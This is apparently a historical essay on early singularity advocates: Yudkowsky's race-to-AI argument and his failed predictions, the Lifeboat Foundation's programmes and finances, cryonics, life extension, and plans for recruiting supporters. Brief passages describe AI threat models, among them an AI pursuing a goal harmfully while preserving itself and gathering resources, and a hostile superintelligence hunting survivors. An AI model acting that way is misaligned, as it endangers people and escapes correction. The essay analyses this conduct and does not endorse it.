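1. Destroying things is easier than building them. Once nanotechnology exists, people will fight a war with it, and that war could kill everyone.
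2. Nobody can suppress nanotechnology or AI for ever, because both keep getting easier until one person can do them alone.
3. So humanity will reach either extinction or a singularity, and the longer the singularity takes, the more likely extinction becomes.
4. Uploading requires far more advanced nanotechnology than destroying the planet does, so the weapons will come before the uploads. An AI needs only computers and could come before the weapons.
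5. Powers that began as humans are no safer than Powers that began as programs. If the machines turn out hostile, the former humans almost certainly will too.
6. If Powers are hostile, only the first person to transcend survives. An average person's chance of being first is one in six billion, and nobody's chance is better than one in a hundred.
7. Nobody knows whether an AI would be benevolent, but there is a substantial chance that it would.

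Let p be the chance that an AI is benevolent and q the chance of successfully transcending alone. Someone who wants to live should build the AI if p is greater than q. Yudkowsky gave several values for both over the course of a year:

| When | p | q | p divided by q |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999, "fifty-fifty coinflip" | 50% | at most 1% | at least 50 |
| October 1999, his lowest figure for p | 10% | at most 1%, as in March | at least 10 |
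| March 2000, two boxes to choose between | at least 30% | at most 0.1% | at least 300 |

Yudkowsky wrote that speed was right "almost regardless" of the odds of AI hostility. He meant that even someone who thinks an AI is nine times as likely to kill everyone as to spare them should build it, as long as the only alternative is to win a race against the whole world.

Den Otter accepted a range of 10% to 70% for p, though he found it somewhat optimistic, but he disputed q. He argued that uploaded people would not be stupid enough to fight to the death and could deter one another as the nuclear powers had. If they struck a deal, each one's chance might be as good as Yudkowsky's with an AI. He would rather face a thousand equals than one vastly superior machine. This is a reasonable reply to the sixth step, which assumes that a hostile contest can have only one survivor, but it doesn't address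 the fourth, because den Otter would still have to survive the years between the first weapons and the first uploads.

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky estimated how many particles each option could provide for computing, and his figures weaken his case for AI. He gave AI a 10% to 70% chance of providing 10⁴⁷ particles, and going it alone at most a 0.1% chance of providing 10⁵⁶. Multiplying the highest chance by the number of particles gives 7 × 10⁴⁶ for AI and 10⁵³ for going alone, so a person who only wanted the most particles should gamble on being first. The case for AI depends on caring more about staying alive than about how much of the universe one owns. Den Otter didn't raise this objection, and said he was interested in survival, not greed.

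### What the comparison leaves out

Someone who compares only p with q must choose between building an AI now and trying to become a god alone. Other options existed, and the posts show why Yudkowsky ignored them.

One was to make the AI safer, which would raise p. In 1998 he did not believe anyone could do this. He thought the forces inside a singularity would overwhelm whatever its makers had intended, and that only some unstable form of insanity could shield an AI from the truth. In October 1999 he still held that if benevolent Powers were possible, it would be because nothing stood in their way, not because people had made "a heroic effort". On this view p is a fixed fact about the universe, so hurrying can't lower it.

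By March 2000 he was weakening that premise himself. He had begun to describe a "Sysop", an AI that would act as a kind of operating system for the human race and protect everyone's freedom. He wrote that people would win if they could give such a machine stable goals of their choosing. If the choice of goals matters, builders can make mistakes, and hurried builders will make more. He later said his early faith in the benevolence of superintelligence was mistaken.

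In July 1999 den Otter considered another option, holding AI back until people could upload. Yudkowsky called the idea absurd. By his dates, nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, AI in 2020, the first uploads in 2040 and uploading that ordinary people could afford in 2060. Den Otter would therefore have to prevent nanowar for 45 years, stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI for 40, and keep dictators from uploading themselves for 20. Den Otter joked that stopping Yudkowsky wouldn't be all that hard, and answered that he needed to wait only for the first uploads, which cut the figures to 25 years without nanowar and 20 without AI.

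Both men were thinking of a delay that one side would impose on the other. The comparison leaves out a verifiable agreement among AI developers to go slower. Yudkowsky's second step was his answer to any such scheme, but it shows only that a ban can't last forever, and a delay needs to last only until someone has learned how to build AI safely.

Whether to delay depends on the danger of waiting, which the comparison of p with q hides. According to the fifth step, human and machine Powers are equally trustworthy. If so, a person who waits for uploading still has roughly the same chance p of meeting kind Powers, plus a small extra chance of winning alone if they are hostile. With p at 50% and q at 1%, that comes to 50.5%, against 50% for building the AI at once. Waiting would then be better only if the chance of surviving the wait were above 99%. The argument therefore depends almost entirely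 on the threat of nanowar rather than on the 50-to-1 ratio of p to q.

The same applies to a pause to make AI safer. In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of "making it". Suppose the other 70% was entirely the risk of nanowar, spread evenly over the 16 years to 2015. The risk would then be about 7% a year, and a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it raised p from 50% to about 54%. If the risk were 0.5% a year, a rise of a quarter of a percentage point would be enough.

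Brown wanted to hurry toward the singularity because people would go on dying until someone achieved practical immortality. He thought people had a very good chance of surviving advanced technology even if nobody built an early AI, and he had heard no story of a bad singularity that made sense to him. His reason for hurrying doesn't depend on the threat of nanowar, but it does require his confidence that the singularity would turn out well.

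### The 2010 deadline

On 1 January 2000, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the list that "the target date is 2010", assuming that work began soon. This was a deadline rather than a forecast, and in the Plan itself he said that 2005 would be better.

Yudkowsky compared the technologies using what he called CRNS time, for "current rate, no singularity". A CRNS date is when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies came first to speed it up. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, but recent breakthroughs and investments had led him to move the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. At these rates, AI would arrive about ten years after nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought a determined effort might close that gap, because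 AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. He ruled out uploading because he thought no effort could close a gap of thirty years.

He was much less clear about the war he was racing against, although his whole timetable depended on it. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that had helped to prevent a nuclear war, and that nanoweapons would lack them. But he admitted that he found it difficult to picture the descent into chaos and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or how long each would take.

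His main dates, including those he had given den Otter in March 1999, can now be checked:

| What he expected | His date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nanowar, at the earliest | 2003 | No nanowar |
| Nanowar, realistically | before 2015 | No nanowar |
| Nanotechnology, even odds | 2010 or earlier | No molecular assemblers |
| Elisson, his own planned seed AI, at the earliest | 2006 | He never built it |
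| Target date for the Plan | 2010, preferably 2005 | No seed AI |
| Seed AI, realistically | 2020 | No seed AI |

The *Eliezer Yudkowsky* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed predictions, confirms that no transformative molecular nanotechnology appeared between 2003 and 2015. The Singularity Institute's forecast was also wrong. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, the institute's best guess in October 2000 was that an AI of more than human ability would arrive between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

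That the war did not happen is weak evidence against him on its own, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. The absence of assemblers is a worse failure, because he had given them a 95% chance of arriving by 2020. AI has advanced a great deal since then and assemblers still do not exist, so spending a few years on safety would have done far less harm than he thought.

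*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* satirizes this kind of reasoning. It multiplies 10⁵² future lives by a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving them, concludes that the world should spend $3 quadrillion on friendly AI, and asks for a million dollars a year. The satire applies to anyone who multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. It fits Yudkowsky's 1999 argument less well, because his probabilities were large. His mistake was to predict a near date for a technology that nobody knew how to build.

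The same post quotes a version of the race argument that does not depend on specific dates. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, and that getting it early would help reduce other risks, including those from nanotechnology. He argued that getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

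## What did people do to prepare?

Den Otter's Singularity Club and Yudkowsky's survival stations seem never to have got past emails and plans. By the early 2000s, though, people who worried about the singularity could donate to the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that aimed to protect humanity from extinction. Others bought vitamins or cryonics contracts in the hope of living to see it.

### The Lifeboat Foundation

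Eric Klien founded the Lifeboat Foundation in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. He had made his money from the stock market and internet businesses. According to the foundation's official biography of him, *Eric Klien*, he had been a cryonicist since 1989 and in 1993 had started a project to build a floating city in the Caribbean, independent of existing governments. In October 2005 he sold his web-hosting company to work on the foundation full-time.

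In an undated brochure, the Lifeboat Foundation divided its work into "shields", which would prevent disasters, and "preservers", which would help civilisation survive them. It listed six current programmes. Four were shields against asteroids, germs, nanotechnology and attacks on the internet. A fifth would use surveillance to catch terrorists before they struck, and the sixth would build self-sustaining space colonies "in case the other defensive strategies fail". It also listed future programmes, such as storing seeds and preserving people's personalities by freezing or uploading them, as well as long-range programmes against hostile aliens and the swelling of the sun.

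In October 2006, Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation* listed the organisation's shield against unfriendly AI only as a future project, which is odd because its mission statement ended with the singularity. Like people on the mailing lists in 1999, Lifeboat worried about nanotechnology before AI. Its best-known adviser, Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and popular writer on the singularity, expected the world to need working defences against nanotechnology by the late 2010s.

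Lifeboat and the Singularity Institute also had people in common. Michael Anissimov was the Institute's advocacy director before he became Lifeboat's fundraising director for North America. Michael Vassar, who was Lifeboat's director of long-term strategy in 2006, became the Institute's president in 2009.

### What AIShield proposed

Lifeboat eventually published an AI programme, which largely supported the Institute's. In *AIShield*, Bach, Berleant and Potapov began from the claim that the best defence against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI. They wanted designers to build empathetic machines that would feel human pain and share human hopes. The surviving version mentions Elon Musk's worries about AI, so someone revised it well after the 2000s.

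They worried most about a machine that pursues a harmless-sounding goal in a harmful way. An AI told to eradicate malaria might do it by killing all mammals. If Plato had built a superhuman AI, it might have created his ideal society and preserved it forever, so that nobody could later improve on it. Almost any such machine would also try to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal.

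Their proposed defences are much weaker than their account of the problem. They thought the first general AI would probably not be friendly, since hardly anyone was trying to make it so and it might arise by accident. In that case, they proposed giving it equal rights, repeatedly asking advanced AIs whether they were becoming self-aware, and treating farm animals better as an example for the machines. They reasoned that a machine without rights would be less likely to grant humans rights once it had overtaken them.

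But Bach and colleagues had also dismissed stories of rebellious robots, arguing that jealousy and aggression come from evolution and that a designer would have no reason to add them. A machine that can't resent slavery has no obvious reason to be grateful for freedom, and equal rights would not stop the malaria machine. Bach and colleagues admitted that they did not know how to guard against a swarm of microscopic intelligent robots, and they invited debate.

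The Lifeboat Foundation (2015) later put a prototype chatbot on its website to explain the risks and benefits of AI. The foundation complained that most Friendly AI research "just produces papers" and did nothing to interest the public. It also hoped the chatbot might lead to algorithms for a real Friendly AI, though answering visitors' questions about AI risk is a much simpler task.

### Advisers and money

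Lifeboat was far better at recruiting advisers than at raising money. The science-fiction writer Robert Sawyer announced in *Scientific Advisory Board* (2006) that he had joined, and he was pleased to be alongside Kurzweil and two Nobel laureates. Lifeboat celebrated its 500th adviser (Lifeboat Foundation, 2008) and later its 1,600th, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram (Lifeboat Foundation, 2011). The income figures below come mainly from its tax filings.

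| Date | Advisers | Programmes | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 221 | | |
| January 2008 | 500 | 24 | budgets of about $50,000 a year, 2007 to 2009 |
| 2010 | | | $36,000 in donations |
| November 2011 | 1,600 | 26 | $50,200 in revenue for the year |
| 2025 | more than 3,000 | | $25,000 sought in its first fundraiser for six years |

In 2011 the Lifeboat Foundation took in roughly $50,200, or about $31 for each adviser. After Klien's pay of $29,800, roughly $20,400 remained, which was less than $800 for each of the 26 programmes before rent and other costs. The Singularity Institute had raised more than $500,000 in 2007, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Archive for the ‘lifeboat’ category* (2008). In late 2011 *Businessweek* reported that Lifeboat had raised a similar amount in its entire history.

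The Lifeboat Foundation had hoped for much more. In *Lifeboat 500*, it asked 500 people to pledge $1,000 a year for 25 years, a total of $12.5 million. It told them they would be "the first vanguard in the real war" to keep new technologies from causing too many casualties, and called a donor who died before the 25 years were up "a fallen comrade in arms". Members could ask for a marble trophy with a working hourglass.

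The Lifeboat Foundation names ten active members of the 500 on its donor list. Kurzweil and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, each gave a little over $10,000. Among the members and larger donors, two had earmarked a total of $3,000 for AIShield, and four had given a total of $3,850 for the shield against nanotechnology.

Bitcoin brought in far larger sums. In 2013, after the bailout of Cyprus cost large depositors part of their savings, the Lifeboat Foundation opened a Bitcoin endowment. Although the foundation also had a programme for mass surveillance of potential terrorists, it said in *Bitcoin Endowment Fund* that it wanted to pay for cryptography because a government with the powers of the one in *1984* might become an existential threat.

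The Lifeboat Foundation's bitcoin endowment fund grew from nearly $100,000 in September 2013 (Lifeboat Foundation, *World’s first bitcoin endowment fund nears one hundred thousand dollars*, 2013) to $500,000 in November (Lifeboat Foundation, *World’s first bitcoin endowment fund passes half a million dollars*, 2013). Both totals include the same pledge of 500 bitcoins, so most of the increase probably came from bitcoin's rising price.

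It is unclear where the money went. In *What happened to the Lifeboat Foundation’s Bitcoin Endowment Fund?* (2021), the cryptocurrency news site Protos reported that the fund's addresses had received 1,172 bitcoins and held 31, although the foundation's website listed about 547. The only uses Protos could identify were buying mining equipment and trading for other currencies. This doesn't show that anyone misspent the money, since coins sent to an exchange may still belong to the foundation. Protos also reported, in *Lifeboat Foundation’s donations are a blast from crypto past*, that some coins seem to have moved between Lifeboat's own addresses. The total received may therefore count those coins twice.

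The US tax authorities revoked the Lifeboat Foundation's charitable exemption in 2020 because it had filed no returns for three years. The foundation did not answer when Protos asked about the revocation. It seems to have regained the exemption, because *Lifeboat Foundation*, its page in the charity directory Gudsy, gives a ruling date of August 2024.

### Did it do anything?

Much of Lifeboat's output was talk. In April 2008 its blog published a proposal to protect cities from nuclear weapons with inflatable plastic domes, at $153 million a city. Lifeboat also planned a free conference in the virtual world Second Life. In 2007 it absorbed the Alliance to Rescue Civilization, a group that wanted a backup of human civilisation on the Moon. It later reported that it had begun designing a space habitat called Ark I.

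The Lifeboat Foundation funded a few small projects. The most relevant was a study of grey goo by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, for which it had set aside money by January 2008, according to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation signs 500th member of scientific advisory board* (2008). Freitas had noticed that several of the chemical reactions needed to build diamond-like machines were barely reliable at room temperature. If every way of building the machines included at least one such reaction, copies made in the wild might contain so many errors that the goo would spread slowly or not at all. This was a sensible, inexpensive question to study, and it concerned the danger that worried the mailing lists most. Lifeboat also paid to fly three classroom experiments on a high-altitude glider and gave seed money to a children's book about a moon base.

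The Lifeboat Foundation mostly produced software and publications, including the chatbot, a Windows program for generating personalised bitcoin addresses, a 730-page anthology, and a blog with nearly 150,000 posts. Protos' *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go* reported that the foundation had shared no proof of development on any of its shields.

Even insiders were unimpressed with the Lifeboat Foundation. Sonia Arrison, an adviser who also gave $500, told a reporter in 2010 that it was "basically a Website, that raises money for various things". The AI researcher Richard Loosemore called it "spectacularly ineffectual" and thought it did nothing except raise money and give Klien a high profile. He mocked its discussion list as a place where a few people argued occasionally. The general mailing list for all advisers holds 40 conversations, though some of the individual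 boards had their own lists.

Harry Bentham, a member of the Lifeboat Foundation's futurist board, wrote on Beliefnet that the foundation had produced no useful research, though he had met useful people through it. He objected mainly that it had given a seat to Pamela Geller, a blogger known for her attacks on Islam. In August 2007, Geller's blog had published a guest post under the name of the foundation's founder, Eric Klien. The post called the foundation's pro-science mission statement a "Trojan Horse meme" and said the real purpose was to gather enough resources for "at least SOME people" to survive what science was about to do. Some readers doubted that Klien had written this passage. If he did, space colonies were his main aim, and the foundation's brochure misleadingly presented them as a last resort.

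Lifeboat does not seem to have answered these critics directly. Its closest reply was a 2011 press release in which it claimed to provide "action as well as words" and said its advisers had written reports, made videos, started forums, organised events and donated money. Most of these activities were forms of communication. Still, $50,000 a year would not have built a bunker, and it is reasonable to judge a think tank on what it publishes.

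Lifeboat's advisers did some of the best work on their own. In 2007 Jason Matheny, who gave Lifeboat about $5,000, published an estimate in the journal *Risk Analysis* that defending the Earth against large asteroids would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved. Lifeboat publicised the paper on its blog. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, later named Lifeboat among the few organisations explicitly focused on reducing global catastrophic risks, though this reflected how few groups worked in the field as much as it reflected Lifeboat's own work.

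### What a refuge could and could not do

The Lifeboat Foundation wanted bunkers as a fallback in case its defences against germs and nanotechnology failed, but it did not find the money for them. It imagined children being born and going to school in a bunker as large as Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse complex in Arizona where eight people lived for two years from 1991. Biosphere 2's managers had to pump in oxygen to keep the residents healthy, which supports Brown's warning to den Otter about closed life support.

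A bunker needn't be nearly that good to protect people from a pandemic. A pathogen doesn't search for survivors, and a sealed community can filter its air and wait for the outbreak to end. The hard part is closing the door before someone brings the infection inside. After a nuclear war, the people in the bunker would have to wait for the fallout to decay and then find a way to grow food, but the danger would still lessen with time.

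Grey goo would be harder to escape because it might consume a bunker. Distance would help, which is the best argument for a colony in space. It would help less if the colonists took nanotechnology with them, as den Otter had proposed, because they could accidentally release grey goo there too.

Unlike these other threats, a hostile superintelligence could go looking for survivors, perhaps to take the materials they were using or to stop them from building a rival. Waiting would make things worse, since the machine could keep improving while the colony's spare parts ran out. If people could reach Mars with 1999's technology, a machine with better technology could easily follow them. A refuge might save people from a more limited AI that wrecked power grids or released a disease and had no further plans, but Vinge described a different danger.

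The people making preparations mostly conceded this when they considered it. Den Otter had admitted that space would not help much against AI. Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that there could be no absolute protection against strong AI. *AIShield* relied on making machines friendly and did not suggest hiding from them. But the foundation usually presented genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as a single list, and donors responded to the whole list. Jim Rutt, a businessman who gave $5,500, wrote that while reading Kurzweil's catalogue of the three risks, he thought "we really better hurry up and get life off of this planet".

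### Cryonics

Some people signed up for cryonics in case they died before the singularity came. A member usually took out life insurance payable to a cryonics organisation and paid yearly dues. Once a doctor had declared the member dead, a team would cool the body and store it in liquid nitrogen. In the late 2000s, the Cryonics Institute in Michigan charged $28,000 for this, while Alcor in Arizona charged $150,000 for a whole body or $80,000 for a head.

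Cryonics, unlike Lifeboat's shields, was an existing service, with staff and bodies stored in tanks, though nobody has ever revived a frozen person. Alcor had somewhat under 1,000 members around 2010, fewer than Lifeboat had advisers. Its members included several people in this history, including Hanson. Yudkowsky had a contract with the Cryonics Institute, and Klien had served on Alcor's investment advisory board.

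Cryonics does nothing to make the singularity safer, and it depends on the singularity going well. Someone has to top up the liquid nitrogen for decades, so a war or an economic collapse could destroy the patients. They also need a future civilisation that can revive them and wants to. If Yudkowsky was right to give humanity at most a 30% chance, the chance of waking up is no higher even with a perfect freezing method, and any doubts about the freezing or the organisation lower it further.

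A cryonics contract may still be worth buying, because a person who dies without one has no chance of being revived, and a person who is frozen and never revived is no worse off than someone who wasn't frozen. Den Otter had signed up for this reason.

### Living long enough

Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman thought that many of their readers need not die. In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, they described three "bridges". The first was diet, exercise, medical tests and a great many supplements, all already available. These would keep people healthy until the second bridge, biotechnology that could slow or reverse ageing. That would keep them alive until the third, when nanotechnology and AI would let them rebuild their bodies.

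Kurzweil was 56 when the book came out, and an average American man of that age could expect to live about 24 more years, until 2028. Soon afterwards, Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045, when he would be 97. To see it, he would have to outlive that estimate by about 17 years, so medical progress would have to add an average of about five months to his life expectancy every year. Between 1950 and 2000, the life expectancy of American men at 65 had risen by less than one month a year.

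If the first bridge works and healthy living gives him ten extra years at the start, he has 34 years left to live and needs 41, so medicine has to add only about two months a year. That is still more than twice the historical rate, but it shows why Kurzweil took the first bridge so seriously, swallowing some 250 supplements a day. There is good evidence for exercise and a sensible diet, but much poorer evidence for supplements. Large trials in the 1990s had found that one of them, beta-carotene, increased lung cancer in smokers. The two men also sold supplements, which gave them a financial interest in the weakest part of the programme.

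Kurzweil expected the singularity to go well, so his third bridge relied on superhuman AI to rescue people. To someone who believed Vinge's warning, the same plan would mean making sure to be alive for the catastrophe.

Bruce Klein (not Eric Klien) founded the Immortality Institute in 2002. It was mainly an online forum for life extensionists, and its stated mission was to conquer "the blight of involuntary death". In 2004 it published *The Scientific Conquest of Death*, a collection of essays to which Kurzweil contributed, and it later changed its name to LongeCity. Like Lifeboat, it produced discussion and publications, but its members could also try the advice on themselves.

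Life extension also attracted bigger donors. In 2006 Thiel pledged up to $3.5 million, roughly 70 times Lifeboat's annual budget, to the Methuselah Foundation, which supported research on reversing ageing. Lifeboat had copied the idea for the Lifeboat 500 from the foundation's donor club, the Methuselah 300.

Anissimov thought the immortalists had their priorities backwards. In an appeal for Lifeboat, he argued that life-extension technology would arrive by default, because people want it and companies can make money from it. He said nobody had a similar incentive to prevent extinction, and if extinction came, the life-extension research would have been for nothing. He called preventing extinction a "loafer problem", since everyone expects someone else to do it.

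He was right about what immortalists should want as a group. If together they raised humanity's chances of survival from 30% to 40%, each would gain more than most supplements could offer. But a single donor with $1,000 a year can't noticeably change those odds, while the same money would easily pay for a cryonics policy of his own. Someone who cares only about his own survival would do better to buy the policy and hope that other people give to Lifeboat.

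The Lifeboat Foundation also shifted towards longevity. Its LifePreserver programme now offers advice on slowing ageing so that readers will still be in good health when better treatments arrive. This is the argument of *Fantastic Voyage* on a smaller scale. In its summary of activities for 2025, the foundation listed dozens of conferences it had supported, mostly ones where its advisers spoke. Eight were about ageing and longevity, and none was devoted to AI safety.

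## How did advocates plan to win over the public?

The Lifeboat Foundation would take money or advice from almost anyone, but Yudkowsky had been far more selective in *The Plan to Singularity*. A long section on "memetics", his word for publicity and persuasion, set out who should hear about the singularity, in what order, and how much they should be told at first.

Yudkowsky wanted to gain supporters and avoid making enemies, but these aims conflict because an article exciting enough to attract a programmer may also alarm a senator. No group was directly opposing the Singularitarians yet, and he hoped to keep it that way.

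### Recruits first

He proposed to address the audiences one at a time. In the short term he wanted founders, funders, writers and "genius-level programmers", and hoped to find them through Slashdot, the cyberculture magazine *Mondo 2000* and two science-fiction magazines.

The "Silicon Crusade" would come next. Once the Singularity Institute existed and looked reputable, articles in *Wired* and well-known converts such as the open-source programmer Eric S. Raymond would win over Silicon Valley as a whole. Yudkowsky considered approaching such people directly but decided against it. Most of them refused unsolicited contact to preserve their sanity, so they would have to read an article and get in touch themselves.

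He wanted to address the general public last, and only when he had to or when the Singularitarians had the resources to handle a public controversy. Waiting too long would let someone else frame the subject. But he thought that if they could reach the singularity without it ever becoming a matter of public policy, "maybe we should".

This order suited how he expected to fund the work. He wrote that even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80% of their money from a few large donors, so he did not count on the middle class for funding. His own institute fit this pattern, with the two largest donors on Emerson's list for March and April 2004 accounting for about 90% of the total.

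The safest path Yudkowsky could imagine required rich Singularitarians, friendly chief executives, politicians who stayed out of the way and no fad television programmes about the singularity. Supercomputer vendors would also have to believe in the project or knowingly ignore it when it was time to run the final program. He thought this was probably impossible because it relied on nobody outside a technophile minority hearing the idea, believing it or passing it on. He assumed that in any large group, at least one person will do the thing you are worried about.

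He used the same rule to dismiss an ethical objection. He asked whether it was right to leave "the average guy" out of humanity's victory, and called the question "somewhat moot", since everyone would find out eventually. That answers only part of the question, because people who find out after the decisive program has run have had no say in it.

Fear of the public also affected the engineering plans. Yudkowsky dropped a plan to run the seed AI on computers all over the Internet, largely because protesters and regulators could easily have targeted it. He wanted backup copies of the project's files in several countries so that the programmers could move to Australia or China if a law blocked their work. In the worst case, they would go underground and use encryption to submit their code anonymously.

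### How many readers make a recruit?

Yudkowsky estimated that it would take at least 1,000 readers to produce one person likely to help in the early stages. He counted only people who read an article, not website hits or subscribers who skipped the page. An audience already at shock level 2 or 3 should produce about ten times as many helpers.

For an article with 50,000 readers, the estimate works out like this:

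- A general audience yields 50,000 ÷ 1,000 = 50 recruits.
- A preselected audience yields 50,000 ÷ 100 = 500 recruits.

Because he wrote "at least", these are upper limits. He had derived the rate from one of his own websites and claimed only that it was right to an order of magnitude, so the 50 could easily have been 5. Even 5 might have been enough if one was rich, since he thought that about $100,000 would start the project and $300,000 would keep it going for three years.

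Emerson's bulletin of May 2004 lists nine donors and nine volunteers, which allows a rough check of the estimate. Recruiting those 18 people would have taken 18,000 readers at a rate of one per 1,000, or 1,800 at one per 100. The technology press had covered the Institute by then, so its readership was probably larger and the estimate looks optimistic. This is not a strong test, though, because the list covers only two months and leaves out anyone who had helped earlier and stopped.

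The estimate also counts only gains. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a later post by a LessWrong member, argued that people who encountered Yudkowsky's grander claims about himself became less likely to work on existential risk because they thought he was seeking status. The post relies on a judgement about human nature rather than a survey, but the estimate omits any such loss. If, out of a thousand readers, one joins and ten decide that the subject is for cranks, the article was worth publishing only if one recruit matters more than ten people put off. That was a reasonable bet for a group that needed a few programmers and a patron, but a worse one for a group that wanted other scientists to take its warning seriously.

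### Three kinds of document

Yudkowsky thought the Web allowed him to write for enthusiasts without frightening everyone else, because a reader could start with something mild and follow links to something stranger. He sorted writing about the singularity by where a reader would meet it:

- **First-step documents** are newspaper and magazine articles, television interviews and any web page that an outside site links to. Most of their audience has never heard of the singularity.
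- **Second-step documents** are the websites that first-step material points to. Their readers were interested, amused or horrified enough to look further.
- **Third-step documents** are all the other singularity sites, which committed Singularitarians read and persistent newcomers eventually reach.

Yudkowsky classed his introductory FAQ as a first-step document, his essay *Staring Into the Singularity* as second-step and the Plan as third-step. He admitted that he had not yet rewritten his sites to fit this scheme.

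Writers were to decide how much to put in each piece based on their readers' shock level. They were to avoid, where possible, moving readers up more than two levels at once, so only people already at level 2 should get a concrete picture of level 4. An article for readers at level 1 or 2 could mention nanotechnology and AI but not Powers. It could explain that nobody can predict what a smarter mind would do, but it should leave out the feedback loop in which smarter minds build still smarter ones.

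He had just told writers to omit the feedback argument, but he allowed those short of space to use it by asking what happens to the doubling of computer speed once computers do the research. He had found this question fairly effective.

The two-level rule works worst for the general public, the largest audience. Yudkowsky thought a writer could say little about the singularity below level 3, and accepted that the public might have to jump three levels.

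He also warned that a reporter might quote any sentence out of context. A friendly author had once quoted one of his exciting conclusions without the reasoning behind it. First-step documents therefore had to be harmless even if someone repeated only the highlights, in the wrong order, to a friend.

### A crusade with salaries

Yudkowsky's Plan reads partly like a start-up's business plan and partly like a call to arms. He wrote that the singularity "deserves to be a crusade" and should become every technology millionaire's favourite charity. He joked about the Singularitarians' "fanatic and ascetic devotion to our Cause" but suggested that they would serve it better if they were very rich. He also imagined selling "Singularity 2005" T-shirts.

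He argued that most of humanity was busy running the factories and getting through another day, and that their work would matter only if somebody was trying to win. Sooner or later, he warned, the odds would run out. Still, he thought the Institute should pay its full-time people properly and make plans that didn't rely on 16-hour days, because heroics were "the wrong attitude" for anyone trying to save a planet from becoming slag.

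Altruism was both a sincere motive and a selling point. Yudkowsky noticed that most writers on future technology were stuck in "gosh-wow mode", so he thought an article about a quest to help everyone would seem fresh even to readers who already knew about AI and nanotechnology.

He called most of the opposition "technophobia". He expected people to object because the singularity contradicted their deepest moral principles or because they had learned their reactions from *Star Trek*. He did not ask whether any of those principles might be right, and he gave little consideration to people who simply didn't want to die. A few months earlier he had put the chance of a benevolent AI somewhere between 10% and 70%, so by his own estimate, fear was a sensible reason for the public to oppose the project.

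He believed that people would take a strange subject seriously if someone asked them to, and he told writers not to rail against superstition. But he did not want the public to vote on the deepest questions about the singularity. He considered these engineering questions, which the engineers should settle like any other feature of the design. If the AI's goals were a political matter, he asked, why shouldn't the government choose them, or every television commentator second-guess the designers? And who had given the Singularitarians the power to decide humanity's fate?

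He meant these questions to show why politics had to stay out. But the last one is fair, and calling the decision "engineering" does not answer it. An engineer can work out whether a design will achieve a goal, but has no special authority to choose the goal for everyone else.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, attacked this attitude in his 2003 *SIAI critique*, accusing the Institute of contempt for the democratic process "based on contempt for the general public". The Plan fits the charge of contempt for democracy better than the charge of contempt for the public. Yudkowsky distrusted power in anyone's hands, including his own board's and that of "a democracy of Singularitarians", and he wanted engineers to be free to take the code and leave if the board interfered.

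### Emotion and honesty

Technophiles tend to distrust appeals to emotion. Yudkowsky agreed that they had good reason to, but told them to get over it. He argued that people need emotions to turn a purpose into action, and that it is rational to be enthusiastic about saving the world. He also thought emotional appeals were tactically necessary, because decades of television had taught audiences that whatever is unnatural is immoral, and offering them eternal life or infinite wealth would only confirm their suspicions. He said writers should appeal to feelings that seemed higher than fear, such as courage in the face of the unknown, the joy of healing the world and the "holiness" of creating a mind without hate.

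The day after announcing the Plan, Yudkowsky (2000) condensed this advice into ten mock-biblical commandments in *Memetics*. Writers who felt strongly should "unashamedly" make their audience feel the same. They should offer knowledge and an end to the suffering of the poor before mentioning immortality, and move endless caveats to a web page. The last commandment was that whatever they said had to be true.

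In the Plan he called this final requirement "invariance under the whole story". A simplified text could change the scale and the details, but the logic and the emotions had to hold up once the reader knew everything. He gave two tests:

1. Someone who goes on to read the full account should not feel that the first article was a lie.
2. Writers may state only what they believe, and may appeal only to emotions that they consider fit to guide themselves.

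Yudkowsky's main example was his expectation that AI-born Powers would rewrite the solar system molecule by molecule. A reader at a low shock level might find it easier to imagine a few benevolent, slightly superhuman people helping out with science. He thought both pictures had the same benefits, risks and hopes, and differed only in the amount of future shock. He forbade writers to describe the milder picture, because they did not believe in it themselves. Instead, they should stay vague and let readers imagine whatever they could cope with.

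This technically passes his tests, but the two pictures carry different risks. If a few clever people turn out badly, others can stop them, but nobody could undo a mistake made by something that was rearranging the solar system. A reader could reasonably welcome the first and refuse the second. A writer who stays vague, expecting readers to imagine the first, isn't lying but is relying on their misunderstanding.

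Yudkowsky similarly wanted people to feel the attraction of the singularity before they encountered a long discussion of its dangers. He granted that someone could see this as leading readers "down the garden path", but he thought that hope could legitimately make a person more willing to accept a necessary risk. He ruled out using that hope to persuade people that there was no risk.

So the emotional appeal and the ethical limits fit together quite well for readers who followed the links, but badly for everyone else. Yudkowsky knew that journalists traditionally tried to present the whole of an idea, and he set this aside because the Web could now supply the rest. But he estimated that at most one general reader in a thousand would become a recruit, and he expected some to stop at the article. Only about half of American adults used the internet in 2000. Readers who never went beyond the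 article never saw the caveats, so the rules did much less to inform the public than to protect recruits from deception.

### The April 2001 release

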